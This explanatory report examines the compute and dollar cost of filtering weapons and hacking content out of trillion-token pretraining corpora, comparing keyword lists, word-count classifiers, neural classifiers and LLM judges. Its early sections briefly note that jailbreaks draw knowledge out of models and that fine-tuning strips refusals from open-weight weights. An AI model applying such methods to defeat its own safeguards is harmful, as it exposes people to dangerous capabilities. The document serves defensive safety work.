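# The compute cost of filtering hazardous content out of trillion-token training corpora

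## What is filtered, and why the cost matters

Pretraining data filtering means removing chosen text from the data a language model first learns from, before training starts. Developers use it mostly to remove junk such as duplicates, spam and garbled pages. Some also remove text about biological and chemical weapons, or about breaking into computers, so that the model doesn't learn how to do serious harm. These collections are so large that even a quick check of each document adds up, and a careful one may cost more than anybody will pay.

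### How a corpus comes together

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents called the pretraining corpus. Later stages, together called post-training, shape how it answers and which requests it refuses. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, the units of text a model reads. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a trillion tokens is about 750 billion words.

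Most of that text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, uses programs to copy web pages in bulk and publishes the copies. Developers add program code, scientific papers, books and crawls from commercial suppliers. Much of the raw text is useless for training. Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the filtering in unusual detail. Reflection, a company that releases open-weight models (models whose learned numbers anyone can download), began with 245 billion web pages. Extracting the text and dropping exact copies left 97 billion documents. The English and technical documents among them contained 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies cut that to 52.7 trillion, simple rules on such things as document length cut it to 19.5 trillion, and trained quality classifiers cut it to 9.7 trillion. After adding other languages, code and scanned documents,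 and making a final selection, Reflection had 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. It used many of them more than once, training on 23.8 trillion tokens in total.

A filter for hazardous text could sit anywhere in that sequence. It would have to process more than ten times as much web text at the start as at the end. The repeats add no compute, since the filter needs to process each document only once.

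Training corpora have grown quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was trained on 300 billion tokens, while the latest publicly documented models used 14 to 36 trillion, according to Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues' *Common Corpus* (2026). Kimi K2, near the bottom of that range, was trained on 15.5 trillion (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025). Alibaba's Qwen 3 is at the top, and even its smallest version was trained on 36 trillion. Some developers don't publish a figure, and NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3, a 2026 model, lists the size of its text data as undisclosed. Research runs are far smaller. *Deep Ignorance*, a study of hazard filtering by the non-profit EleutherAI, used a main corpus of 500 billion tokens, and its filter processed more than 400 million documents.

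### Why take the text out beforehand

Developers usually guard against misuse by training the model, after pretraining, to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge is still in the model, though, and a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") can draw it out. Refusal training protects open-weight models even less. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two such models, says that determined attackers could fine-tune them (train them a little further) until the refusals no longer hold, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Monitoring software that runs alongside the model doesn't help either, because whoever holds the weights can switch it off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

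Unlearning, an alternative to filtering, tries to erase the knowledge after the model has learned it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, their account of experiments at Anthropic, that existing methods struggle to do this completely without damaging other abilities. Fine-tuning can also bring the knowledge back quickly. Filtering avoids both problems, because a jailbreak cannot extract what the model never learned. To add the knowledge, an attacker has to find the missing text and pay to train the model on it. Even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant papers, EleutherAI's filtered models scored lower than an unfiltered one on a test of hazardous biology.

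Filtering is probably not the most durable protection available. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as their test case and added a step in which training actively pushes a model away from the unwanted material. At one billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), their model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as one protected by filtering alone did. Their method still starts from a filtered corpus, so it doesn't remove the need to sort the documents.

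Filtering gives little protection when the hazardous information is in the prompt. EleutherAI had a Claude model write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazard-related biology papers, then tested its filtered models on them. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it. Filtering removes knowledge from the weights, but the model can still reason about text that a user pastes in or that it fetches from the web. EleutherAI therefore recommends combining filtering with other defences. It also suggests that a company hosting its own model could make use of this limitation by giving only vetted users access to a library of dual-use text, meaning text with both peaceful and harmful applications.

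Filtering works better for some kinds of content than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it effective against some undesired capabilities but cautions that whether a text is harmful depends on its context. Casper and colleagues think the research so far supports filtering out whole fields of science or engineering, but counts against filtering out toxic language or narrow scientific topics. They leave the question open for hacking because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

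### Who reports doing it

The clearest case is OpenAI, which filtered the pretraining data of both gpt-oss models for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to its 2025 model card. It reused filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model. Casper and colleagues cite a later test that found the filtering ineffective. At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with and one without the text that their filter had flagged.

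In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model and from the environments it used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. This was probably not pretraining filtering in the strict sense, because Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, places the removal in mid-training, a shorter stage that follows pretraining.

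In a developer's report, "safety filtering" can also refer to removing other kinds of content. Reflection lists pretraining filters among the safety measures for its Beam model, but these removed sexual content and personal data. The company plans to add detection tailored to individual harms in later models. Outside language models, developers of models trained on DNA and protein sequences remove data on dangerous pathogens, as Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*.

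The true list is surely longer. Most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), but they rarely publish how much text they removed or how much compute the filter used. "They are incredibly secretive," Stella Biderman, a researcher on the EleutherAI study, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Anyone who wants to know how much compute a filter needs has to work it out from open research.

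### Keyword lists, classifiers and judges

The oldest kind of filter is a keyword list, or blocklist. A program searches each document for exact matches to the listed terms and applies a rule to decide whether to flag it for removal or closer inspection. EleutherAI's list had about 6,000 terms, and its filter flagged documents that contained at least two of them. Chen and colleagues instead measured the density of listed names in each document. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use the same tools, keyword matching suits specific facts and events, while trained models can also pick out more abstract ideas. Keyword matching ignores how a document uses a term, so it can flag a newspaper report for containing the same two terms as a laboratory protocol.

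A classifier is a model that gives each document a score for belonging to the hazardous category. It learns from examples that people or other models have labelled. The simplest classifiers use only the words and word pairs in a document. More elaborate ones are small language models that process words in context, so they can more often tell a newspaper report from a protocol. The accuracy of both kinds depends on their examples, and because labelled hazardous text is scarce, developers often have a large model write some. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and a classifier that scores single tokens lets a developer remove those passages and keep the rest.

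A judge is a large language model that labels documents according to a written definition of the hazard. It needs no training for the task, and changing the definition means editing a page of instructions. Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's stronger models, a "constitution" that set out which content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons counted as harmful. A judge's labels can also be used to train a smaller classifier, a technique known as distillation. Reflection did this with several hundred thousand documents that a judge had labeled for quality.

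### Counting the catches and the losses

All of these filters remove some harmless documents and miss some hazardous ones. In an invented example, a corpus of one million documents contains 2,000 hazardous ones, and a filter removes 10,000 documents.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Removed | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 |
| Kept | 200 | 989,800 | 990,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

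Prevalence is the share of all documents that are hazardous, here 2,000 in a million, or 0.2%. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, here 1,800 of 2,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, here only 1,800 of 10,000, or 18%. Although more than four out of five removed documents were harmless, the filter lost less than 1% of all the harmless text. Whether this loss matters depends on what the documents were about. They tend to come from subjects close to the hazardous ones, and Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter for weapons content did its damage mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

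The developer balances the two kinds of error by setting the threshold, the classifier score above which a document is removed. Suppose a higher threshold removes only 2,000 documents, of which 1,200 are hazardous. Precision rises to 60%, and recall falls to 60%. Changing the threshold generally improves one and worsens the other, so improving both usually requires a better classifier.

Precision falls sharply as the prevalence of hazardous documents falls, and the developer does not control prevalence. If only 200 of the million documents were hazardous, a filter with the same error rates as in the table would catch 180 of them and still remove about 8,200 harmless ones. Precision would drop to about 2%.

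### The price of reading everything

Nobody knows beforehand which 2,000 documents are hazardous, so the filter has to process all one million. The cost therefore depends on the size of the corpus and hardly at all on how much hazardous text it contains, and small differences in price per token add up to large sums. One US cent per million tokens comes to $5,000 for a research corpus of 500 billion tokens and $360,000 for one of 36 trillion.

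That is why a developer may not use the most accurate filter. In the first tests by Chen and colleagues, the judge built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated harmful from harmless text better than anything else they tried, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model. The Reflection Team took a similar approach when it sorted web text by subject and quality. It used lightweight classifiers to score all 97 billion documents and ran the judges on samples.

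The cost of filtering is separate from the cost of training a model on the remaining data. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour), and OpenAI would have needed roughly that many with or without a filter. The two costs are still related. A developer who wants a trillion tokens after a filter discards 10% must scan about 1.11 trillion. A bad filter can also add training costs that no scanning budget includes, because the developer may discover the failure only at the end of a long training run and may then have to repeat it.

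Researchers often report the compute used for filtering as a percentage of the compute used for training; EleutherAI reports under 1% for its own filtering. This percentage is useful to someone who already plans to train a model, but it depends on the model as much as on the filter. Larger models need more arithmetic per training token, while scanning the corpus takes the same amount of compute regardless of the model's size. If the model were a tenth of the size, the percentage for the same scan would be about ten times as high.

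The distinction matters most to universities and non-profit groups. Biderman told Fortune that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive and slow. But such a study includes training several models from scratch to measure the filter's effects, and EleutherAI says the cost and effort of pretraining have historically been the barrier. If a group filters a public corpus, such as the two trillion tokens of openly licensed text that Langlais and colleagues assembled, and publishes the result for others to train on, it pays for the scan and for checking that the filter works.

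## How to work out the cost of scanning a corpus

The amount of arithmetic in a scan depends mainly on the size of the scanning model and the length of the corpus. Dividing that amount by a processor's speed gives the processor-hours needed, and multiplying the hours by the hourly rental price gives the cost in dollars. This is a minimum, because processors in a real scan often sit idle for part of the time.

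### Two operations per weight

For every token, the processor multiplies each of a model's parameters, or weights, by an input and adds the product to a running total. That makes two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight, one multiplication and one addition, as *CWM* (2025), a technical report on an open-weight coding model, sets out. A classifier with n parameters therefore needs about 2n FLOP per token, and a scan of T tokens needs

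scan = 2 × n × T

For example, a classifier with 0.4 billion parameters needs 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to get through 15 trillion tokens.

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per weight and token. The model first predicts the next token, and this "forward pass" costs the same 2 FLOP per weight as a scan. A "backward pass" then works out how each weight should change to improve the prediction. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because the software has to trace the error back through both the weights and the inputs to every layer. Training a model of N parameters on D tokens therefore needs

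training = 6 × N × D

This rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and researchers still use it. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, has the same factor of 6. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the cost of a scan as a share of training:

scan ÷ training = (n ÷ 3N) × (T ÷ D)

The first factor compares the sizes of the two models, and it includes a 3 because a scan needs no backward pass. A model that processed its own training set once more to label it would use a third as much compute as its training did. The second factor is the amount of text scanned divided by the amount trained on. It equals 1 when the developer scans exactly the tokens that go into training, rises above 1 when some scanned text is discarded, and falls below 1 when training repeats documents. If the corpus and the training run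 grow in the same proportion, the share stays the same.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. For these models, n and N are the numbers of parameters active on a single token, which may be a small part of the total.

Building the classifier also takes compute. EleutherAI used about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for this, nearly all of it to have large models label and write example documents. Running the finished classifier on the documents that the keyword list had flagged took less than half as much. The compute needed to build a classifier doesn't grow with the corpus, so it matters most in small projects. EleutherAI's figure would add about 1.5% to the compute for a full scan of 15 trillion tokens with a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier.

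Both rules are approximations because they leave out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same passage, which grows with the passage's length. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* treats this work as small enough to ignore when the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) is much more than a twelfth of the passage length. Small classifiers don't always meet that condition. By the paper's formula, a classifier of width 896 does about 10% more work than the simple rule predicts on passages of 1,024 tokens, and about 75% more on passages of 8,192. The equations in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) show that the correction shrinks as models grow, so the rule is least accurate for the small models that need the least compute to run as filters.

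The training rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token can also be inaccurate. EleutherAI measured 8.32 in its own runs, mainly because it used a memory-saving technique that repeats forward passes. One full repeat would raise the figure from 6 to 8. For a developer who trains this way, filtering's share of total compute is a little over a quarter smaller than an estimate based on 6 FLOP.

### From FLOP to GPU-hours and dollars

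To convert FLOP into GPU-hours, divide by the number of operations that one processor really completes in an hour:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds)

The manufacturer publishes the peak speed. For the H100, an Nvidia processor common in research clusters, it is 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format usual for training. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a job achieves. EleutherAI reports 56% for its training runs, but that counts the repeated forward passes as work. The figure is about 41% if only the 6ND FLOP required by the training rule are counted.

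Larger jobs can reach a lower share of the hardware's peak speed. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024. By the same rule, that run reached about 30% of peak, including the time lost to crashes and restarts. It is therefore fair to assume 40% for a job that runs well, which means one H100 completes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour.

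What an hour costs depends on who is asking. In mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals from specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index gives more weight to large rentals. The median advertised price, across 36 listings, was $3.53, and a small customer without a negotiated contract should probably budget for something closer to that. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens on H100s at 40% utilisation, the costs are:

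| Model that does the scanning | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 billion parameters | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 2,100 | $5,800 | $7,400 |
| 0.4 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 8,400 | $23,000 | $30,000 |
| 8 billion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 170,000 | $460,000 | $590,000 |
| 70 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 million | $4.0 million | $5.2 million |

The two smaller models are typical in size for classifiers, and the two larger ones are open-weight models that could serve as judges. On a cluster of 64 H100s, the 0.4-billion-parameter classifier would finish in five and a half days, while the 70-billion-parameter model would take more than two and a half years.

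For each billion parameters, a model needs about five seconds of H100 time to process a million tokens. At $2.74 an hour, that costs roughly 0.4 cents, so an 8-billion-parameter model costs about three cents per million tokens, before any provider's mark-up.

These prices will soon be out of date. Ettinger and colleagues priced their H100s at $2 an hour in 2025. At the end of November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of Nvidia hardware. However, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that H100 prices were still rising in the week to November 28. Even if the price halved, the choice of model would affect the cost far more, because the largest model in the table costs 700 times as much as the smallest.

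Newer processors don't always make a scan cheaper. The same EconoTimes article puts the Nvidia B200 at $9.52 an hour. At that price, a B200 would have to scan the corpus about three and a half times as fast as an H100 at $2.74 an hour to save any money.

### A small model can cost less than its filter

One set of experiments shows how widely a filter's share of training compute can vary with the size of the model in training. For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford trained models of several sizes and filtered their data with a 224-million-parameter classifier. If the classifier processes the whole training set once, T equals D and the share is simply n ÷ 3N:

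| Model in training | Scan as a share of training |
|---|---:|
| 61 million parameters | 122% |
| 521 million | 14% |
| 1.8 billion | 4% |

Filtering takes more compute than training the smallest model. In practice, one scan can be used for the whole series of models, so its compute is shared among them.

The estimate also depends on which of the classifier's parameters are counted. The classifier combines two language models, one that processes text from left to right and one from right to left, and 224 million is probably the size of each, which would double the compute. But about 90 million of the parameters in each model belong to a table that converts tokens into numbers. Looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic, and a classifier, unlike a model in training, doesn't need the table again to predict the next word. With both corrections, the shares are about 5% for the largest model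 and 150% for the smallest, not far from the simple estimate.

The same reasoning explains why Rathi and Radford didn't use their best labelling tool on the whole corpus. To create training examples for the classifier, they used the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model with nine billion parameters. They call running the model over an entire pretraining corpus "prohibitively expensive". By the formula, that would have taken about 1.65 times as much compute as training their largest model.

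Scanning takes a quickly shrinking share of training compute as the trained model gets bigger. The classifier that EleutherAI used, ModernBERT-large, has 395 million parameters, and the models it trained have 6.9 billion. If the classifier had processed every document, the scan would have used 1.9% as much compute as training by the formula, or 1.4% using the measured training compute. For a 70-billion-parameter model, a classifier of about that size would use only 0.2%. A developer of very large models can therefore use a filter that would take a large share of compute for a research model. The 8-billion-parameter judge in the dollar table would use less than 4% of the compute needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text.

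### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is probably idle time. At 40% utilisation, a 0.1-billion-parameter classifier on a single H100 would process about two million tokens a second, or some 1,600 average web documents. CPUs have to fetch, decompress and split up the text at the same pace. If they fall behind, the GPU sits idle while the customer still pays for the hour. A 70-billion-parameter model processes fewer than 3,000 tokens a second on the same hardware, so it rarely runs short of text. The 40% assumption is therefore less reliable for smaller classifiers.

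EleutherAI's filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, the classifier's arithmetic would take only about 50 GPU-hours. Part of the remaining time probably went to the keyword search, which runs on CPUs. Filtering came to less than 1% of training measured in FLOP, but nearly a fifth measured in GPU-hours. Anyone who rents processors by the hour would need to budget for the GPU-hours.

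EleutherAI's FLOP count also omits work done on CPUs, on the grounds that it costs very little by comparison. That is reasonable for the arithmetic, but the text also has to be stored and moved. At around four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens fill about 60 terabytes before compression. Copying that to a rented cluster takes over 13 hours at ten gigabits per second, and a group that starts renting GPUs before the copy is complete wastes money.

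Unlike a classifier, a judge has to write its answer, which costs more per token than reading a document. The model can read many tokens in parallel, but it writes them one at a time, and the processor has to load the weights from memory again for each one. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 study by a company that publishes computing price indexes, estimates $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens on rented hardware that is always busy. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains about 12 billion documents if their average length matches EleutherAI's. At Ornn's rates, a one-token verdict on each document would cost a few thousand dollars in total. A 100-token explanation of each would cost $150,000 to $430,000, which approaches the cost of having an 8-billion-parameter model process the whole corpus. The judge also has to process its instructions with every document,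 unless the software can store the result and reuse it.

The cost also depends on whether the filter reads long documents in full. ModernBERT accepts at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so EleutherAI divided longer documents into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. The scientific PDFs that Ettinger and colleagues collected include 22.3 million documents of more than about 8,000 tokens, totaling 640 billion tokens. Reading only the first 8,192 tokens of each would save about $700 with a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier, but it would leave roughly 70% of that text unchecked. The saving is too small to justify the gap, because these documents are the kind that might contain detailed laboratory methods.

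The formula gives the compute for one pass over the corpus, and a project may need several. Changing the threshold takes almost no compute if the developer has saved the scores. EleutherAI, for instance, made a stricter and a looser filter from the same classifier by using two thresholds. If the developer changes the definition of the hazard or improves the classifier, it has to process the text again. Running a separate classifier for each of biology, chemistry and cyber would also triple the compute, though a single model that gives three scores avoids this.

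### Where in the sequence to filter

The easiest way to reduce T is to run the hazard filter late, after the developer has removed copies and junk. Reflection's figures for its English and technical web text show how much this can save. At $2.74 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, a scan at each point would cost:

| Point at which the scan takes place | Trillion tokens | 0.4-billion-parameter classifier | 8-billion-parameter judge |
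|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before removing near-copies | 111 | $170,000 | $3.4 million |
| After removing near-copies | 52.7 | $81,000 | $1.6 million |
| After simple rules on length and the like | 19.5 | $30,000 | $600,000 |
| After quality classifiers | 9.7 | $15,000 | $300,000 |

Removing near-copies first also prevents the filter from catching one version of a document close to the threshold and missing another.

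Sampling can reduce T further, because developers rarely train on everything they clean. Ettinger and colleagues published a pool of nine trillion cleaned tokens but drew a mix of about six trillion from it for training, repeating some of the better documents. Scanning only the mix would save at least a third, and more if the filter skips the repeats. With the 0.4-billion-parameter classifier, that comes to about $4,600.

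Scanning the whole pool may still be the better choice at that level of compute. The labels remain useful when the developer changes the mix, and other groups can use them too. Clean documents left out of the mix can also help replace the text that the filter removes. EleutherAI instead repeated a little of the remaining text, so that its filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens. A developer who prefers fresh documents has to scan those as well. With a judge of eight billion parameters or more, the case for scanning as little as possible is stronger.

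Scanning only the text for the later part of training saves too little money to justify the loss in effectiveness. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford filtered out medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous content. When they started filtering after the first 40% of training, the filter was about ten times less effective. For the 0.4-billion-parameter classifier and 15 trillion tokens, skipping that 40% would save about $9,000.

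## Keyword lists and word-count classifiers on ordinary processors

Keyword searches and classifiers that count words don't run a neural network, and they need so little arithmetic that ordinary processors (CPUs) are enough. Running the smallest neural classifier priced above over 15 trillion tokens would cost about $5,800. A keyword search of the same text would cost perhaps $30 in CPU time, and a word-count classifier would cost several hundred dollars. At these prices, the harmless text a filter removes and the hazardous text it misses matter far more than compute when choosing a filter.

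### Thousands of terms in one pass

*Efficient String Matching* (Aho and Corasick, 1975) shows how to search a text for many terms in one pass, so a list of 6,000 terms does not require 6,000 passes. The program first merges the terms into an automaton, a branching structure in which terms that begin with the same letters share a path. It then reads the text letter by letter and keeps track of the longest string, ending at the current letter, that could be the start of a listed term.

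Their example has four listed words (he, she, his and hers) and the text "ushers":

| Letter read | Longest possible start of a listed word | Words found |
|---|---|---|
| u | none | |
| s | s | |
| h | sh | |
| e | she | she, he |
| r | her | |
| s | hers | hers |

At the fifth letter, the program has matched "she" and reads an r, but no listed word starts with "sher". It follows a link already built into the automaton from "she" to "he", the longest ending of "she" that also starts a listed word. From "he", the letter r leads to "her", so the program doesn't have to reread any text.

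Each of these fallbacks shortens the remembered string by at least one letter, and each new letter lengthens it by at most one, so there can't be more fallbacks than letters. The program therefore makes fewer than 2n moves on a text of n letters, however long the list is. When Aho and Corasick put the method into a library's search program, typical searches ran five to ten times as fast.

In practice, a longer list slows the search a little. Kanda, Akabe and Oda (2022), in *Engineering faster double-array Aho-Corasick automata*, searched a million English sentences for lists of common words. The search took 0.53 seconds with 1,000 words on the list, 0.60 with 10,000, and 1.06 with a million. The slowdown comes mostly from memory use. The automaton for 10,000 words takes about 400 kilobytes, which fits in the processor's fast cache, while the one for a million takes more than 30 megabytes.

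Those timings imply a speed of roughly 90 to 170 megabytes a second, presumably on one processor core. At that speed, searching the 60 terabytes of text in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take 100 to 190 core-hours, or up to three hours on a 64-core server. If the server costs $11 an hour, the search would cost $15 to $35. Searching for the terms on a hazard list might be faster, because they are rare, whereas Kanda and colleagues' program reported dozens of matches in every sentence. The estimate excludes fetching and decompressing the text, which would probably take longer than the search.

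In the toy example, the program found three words inside "ushers", none of which is a separate word there. A filter has to check that each match starts and ends at a word boundary, or it will find short terms and abbreviations inside longer words.

### Which terms to list, and how many to require

A good term is common in hazardous documents and, more importantly, rare in harmless ones. The invented corpus from the first section has 2,000 hazardous documents in a million. Suppose one term appears in 20% of the hazardous documents and 0.01% of the harmless ones. It flags 400 hazardous documents and about 100 harmless ones, so its precision is 80%. Another term appears in 60% of the hazardous documents and 3% of the harmless ones. It flags 1,200 hazardous documents and about 30,000 harmless ones, so its precision is only 4%. A developer who looked only at the hazardous documents would still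 rank it above the first term.

The harmless text used for this comparison should come from the same field as the hazardous documents. A laboratory term might appear in one web page in 10,000 but in one biology paper in 20. It looks like an excellent term when compared against the whole web, but listing it could remove 5% of the biology papers from the corpus. The usual remedy is to count each candidate term in ordinary specialist papers too, and drop terms that are nearly as common there as in the hazardous documents.

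Requiring two different terms, as EleutherAI did, removes many accidental matches. If harmless documents contained an average of 0.05 listed terms each, scattered at random, about 4.9% would contain at least one and only 0.12% at least two. The real gain is smaller because technical terms cluster. A review of vaccine research that contains one listed term may well contain five. The two terms should be different because a document that uses a word in an innocent sense often repeats it.

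A fixed match threshold is more likely to flag long documents by chance. At the same random rate, a book 100 times as long as the average document would contain five listed terms on average, and the rule of two would flag 96% of such books. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the number of matches by the document's length, but that method can miss two hazardous pages in an otherwise harmless book. A developer could instead count matches within a moving window of a few hundred words. This adds almost no computation, because the automaton already outputs the position of each match.

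### From matching words to weighing them

A keyword list gives every listed term the same weight and ignores all other words. A word-count classifier learns a weight for each word from labelled examples. Corpus developers often use fastText, a free program described in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016).

FastText splits a document into words and bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words). It stores a vector for each, typically a list of about 100 numbers, and averages the vectors of everything in the document. It then multiplies the average by a set of weights, w, to get a score for each category:

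score = w · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) ÷ m

Here v₁ to vₘ are the vectors of the document's m words and bigrams. A final step converts the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. During training, the program adjusts the vectors and the weights until the scores fit the labels.

Because the formula only adds and multiplies, weighting each vector and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then weighting. A trained fastText model with two categories therefore works like a very long keyword list that gives each word and bigram a positive or negative value. Training can make a technical term count towards "hazardous" and news vocabulary count against it.

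A fastText classifier needs about 200 additions to score each word, while a neural classifier with 0.4 billion parameters needs 800 million operations per token. Training fastText also takes little compute. "Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification" (2016) reports training it on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on a standard multicore CPU.

Labelling the training documents takes more effort. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's system for cleaning web text, including a fastText quality classifier trained on 200,000 documents, half good examples and half drawn from the rest of the corpus. For a hazard filter, the harmless half should include plenty of ordinary biology, chemistry or security writing. Otherwise the classifier can score well in training just by detecting the subject, and will then remove the whole subject from the corpus.

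The scores are also hard to interpret as probabilities. Gowtham and colleagues combined two fastText classifiers and kept a document if its score reached 0.025 on one or 0.76 on the other. A developer has to set the threshold by testing it on text from the real corpus.

### How accurate word counts are

*LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compares neural models with Complement Naive Bayes, an older word-count method based on how often each word and bigram appears under each label. The table gives the share of texts each model labelled correctly and the time it took per text when processing them one at a time.

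| Model | News, 4 topics | Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | Reviews, positive or negative | Time per text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word counts, on a CPU | 89.1% | 71.2% | 88.2% | 0.03–0.14 ms |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | 90.6% | 67.2% | 93.5% | 5.4 ms |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 76.3% | 97.2% | 42–97 ms |
| Qwen3.6-27B, prompted | 89.0% | 71.8% | 97.8% | 13–19 s |

On the two topic tests, word counts did about as well as a prompted model with 27 billion parameters, though they needed around 10,000 labelled examples to do so. They did much worse on reviews, probably because whether a review is favourable depends more on how the words combine. In hazard filtering, word counts should therefore be better at detecting whether a document is about a dangerous subject, which is a question of topic, than whether it contains usable instructions, which is closer to the review test.

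Ettinger and colleagues tested fastText itself on a larger scale, sorting the web text for Olmo 3 into 24 topics. To use less compute than an existing 140-million-parameter classifier, they trained a fastText model on labels from large language models. On 20,000 held-out documents, precision and recall were both 76% overall. In the science, mathematics and technology category, the model found 69% of the documents, and a third of the documents it put there belonged elsewhere. A fastText hazard filter would probably do worse, because a hazard category is much narrower than any of these topics and similar harmless documents outnumber the hazardous ones.

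### What the scans cost

The measured speed advantage of word counts is smaller than the arithmetic suggests, because neural models run on GPUs and can process many texts at once. In Sada and colleagues' tests with batches of texts, word counts on a CPU were 5 to 16 times as fast as DistilBERT on an older GPU. Gowtham and colleagues report a 43-fold gap, with fastText classifying 100 billion tokens in 30 minutes and a 110-million-parameter neural classifier taking 1,290 minutes. At those rates, 15 trillion tokens would take about three days with fastText and more than four months with the neural classifier. Running two fastText classifiers together took an hour per 100 billion tokens.

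For an actual bill, the best source is Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents, collected by Common Crawl between 2013 and 2024, and cut them to 38.7 billion with rules and small classifiers. This took about 1,030 hours on a large rented CPU server and cost around $11,300. One server would have needed 43 days, and ten could have finished in just over four. Splitting the bill according to the time each step took gives:

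| Step | Share of time | Approximate cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Banned words in web addresses | 1.7% | $190 |
| Document length and symbols | 12.2% | $1,370 |
| Repetition within a document | 31.4% | $3,550 |
| Removing unwanted lines | 10.0% | $1,130 |
| English-language filter (fastText) | 14.3% | $1,620 |
| Rules for suspicious sentences | 5.9% | $660 |
| Quality classifiers | 24.6% | $2,780 |

The fastText language filter ran after the steps that removed most of the documents, so it processed just over 50 billion, at about three cents per million. The quality classifiers, probably also word-count models, cost about seven cents per million. At those rates, a fastText hazard filter would cost $400 to $900 for the 12 billion or so documents in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, compared with about $23,000 for the 0.4-billion-parameter neural classifier. A developer who already runs a cleaning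 process like this one could add the hazard filter as another step without paying to load the text again.

How well the software is written can affect compute use as much as the method does. Gowtham and colleagues measured about 300 CPU-hours per terabyte for two widely used cleaning systems and 47 for their own. They were promoting their system, but a sixfold difference is plausible for programs that process text at this scale.

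Checking web addresses takes the least compute, because the program doesn't have to read the page. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes one list of 4.6 million blocked addresses and another of 13 million unsafe domains. Such lists work well for pornography and spam, which tend to have their own sites. They would catch little hazardous science, because a hazardous paper is usually on the same journal site as thousands of harmless ones.

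### A keyword filter that removed a tenth of the corpus

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used only keywords to filter 550 billion tokens. They removed most writing about AI, rather than weapons content, to test whether a model behaves worse after training on stories and articles about AI systems that behave badly. Their filter is still a useful guide because they describe it in detail and a keyword list for hazardous content would work the same way.

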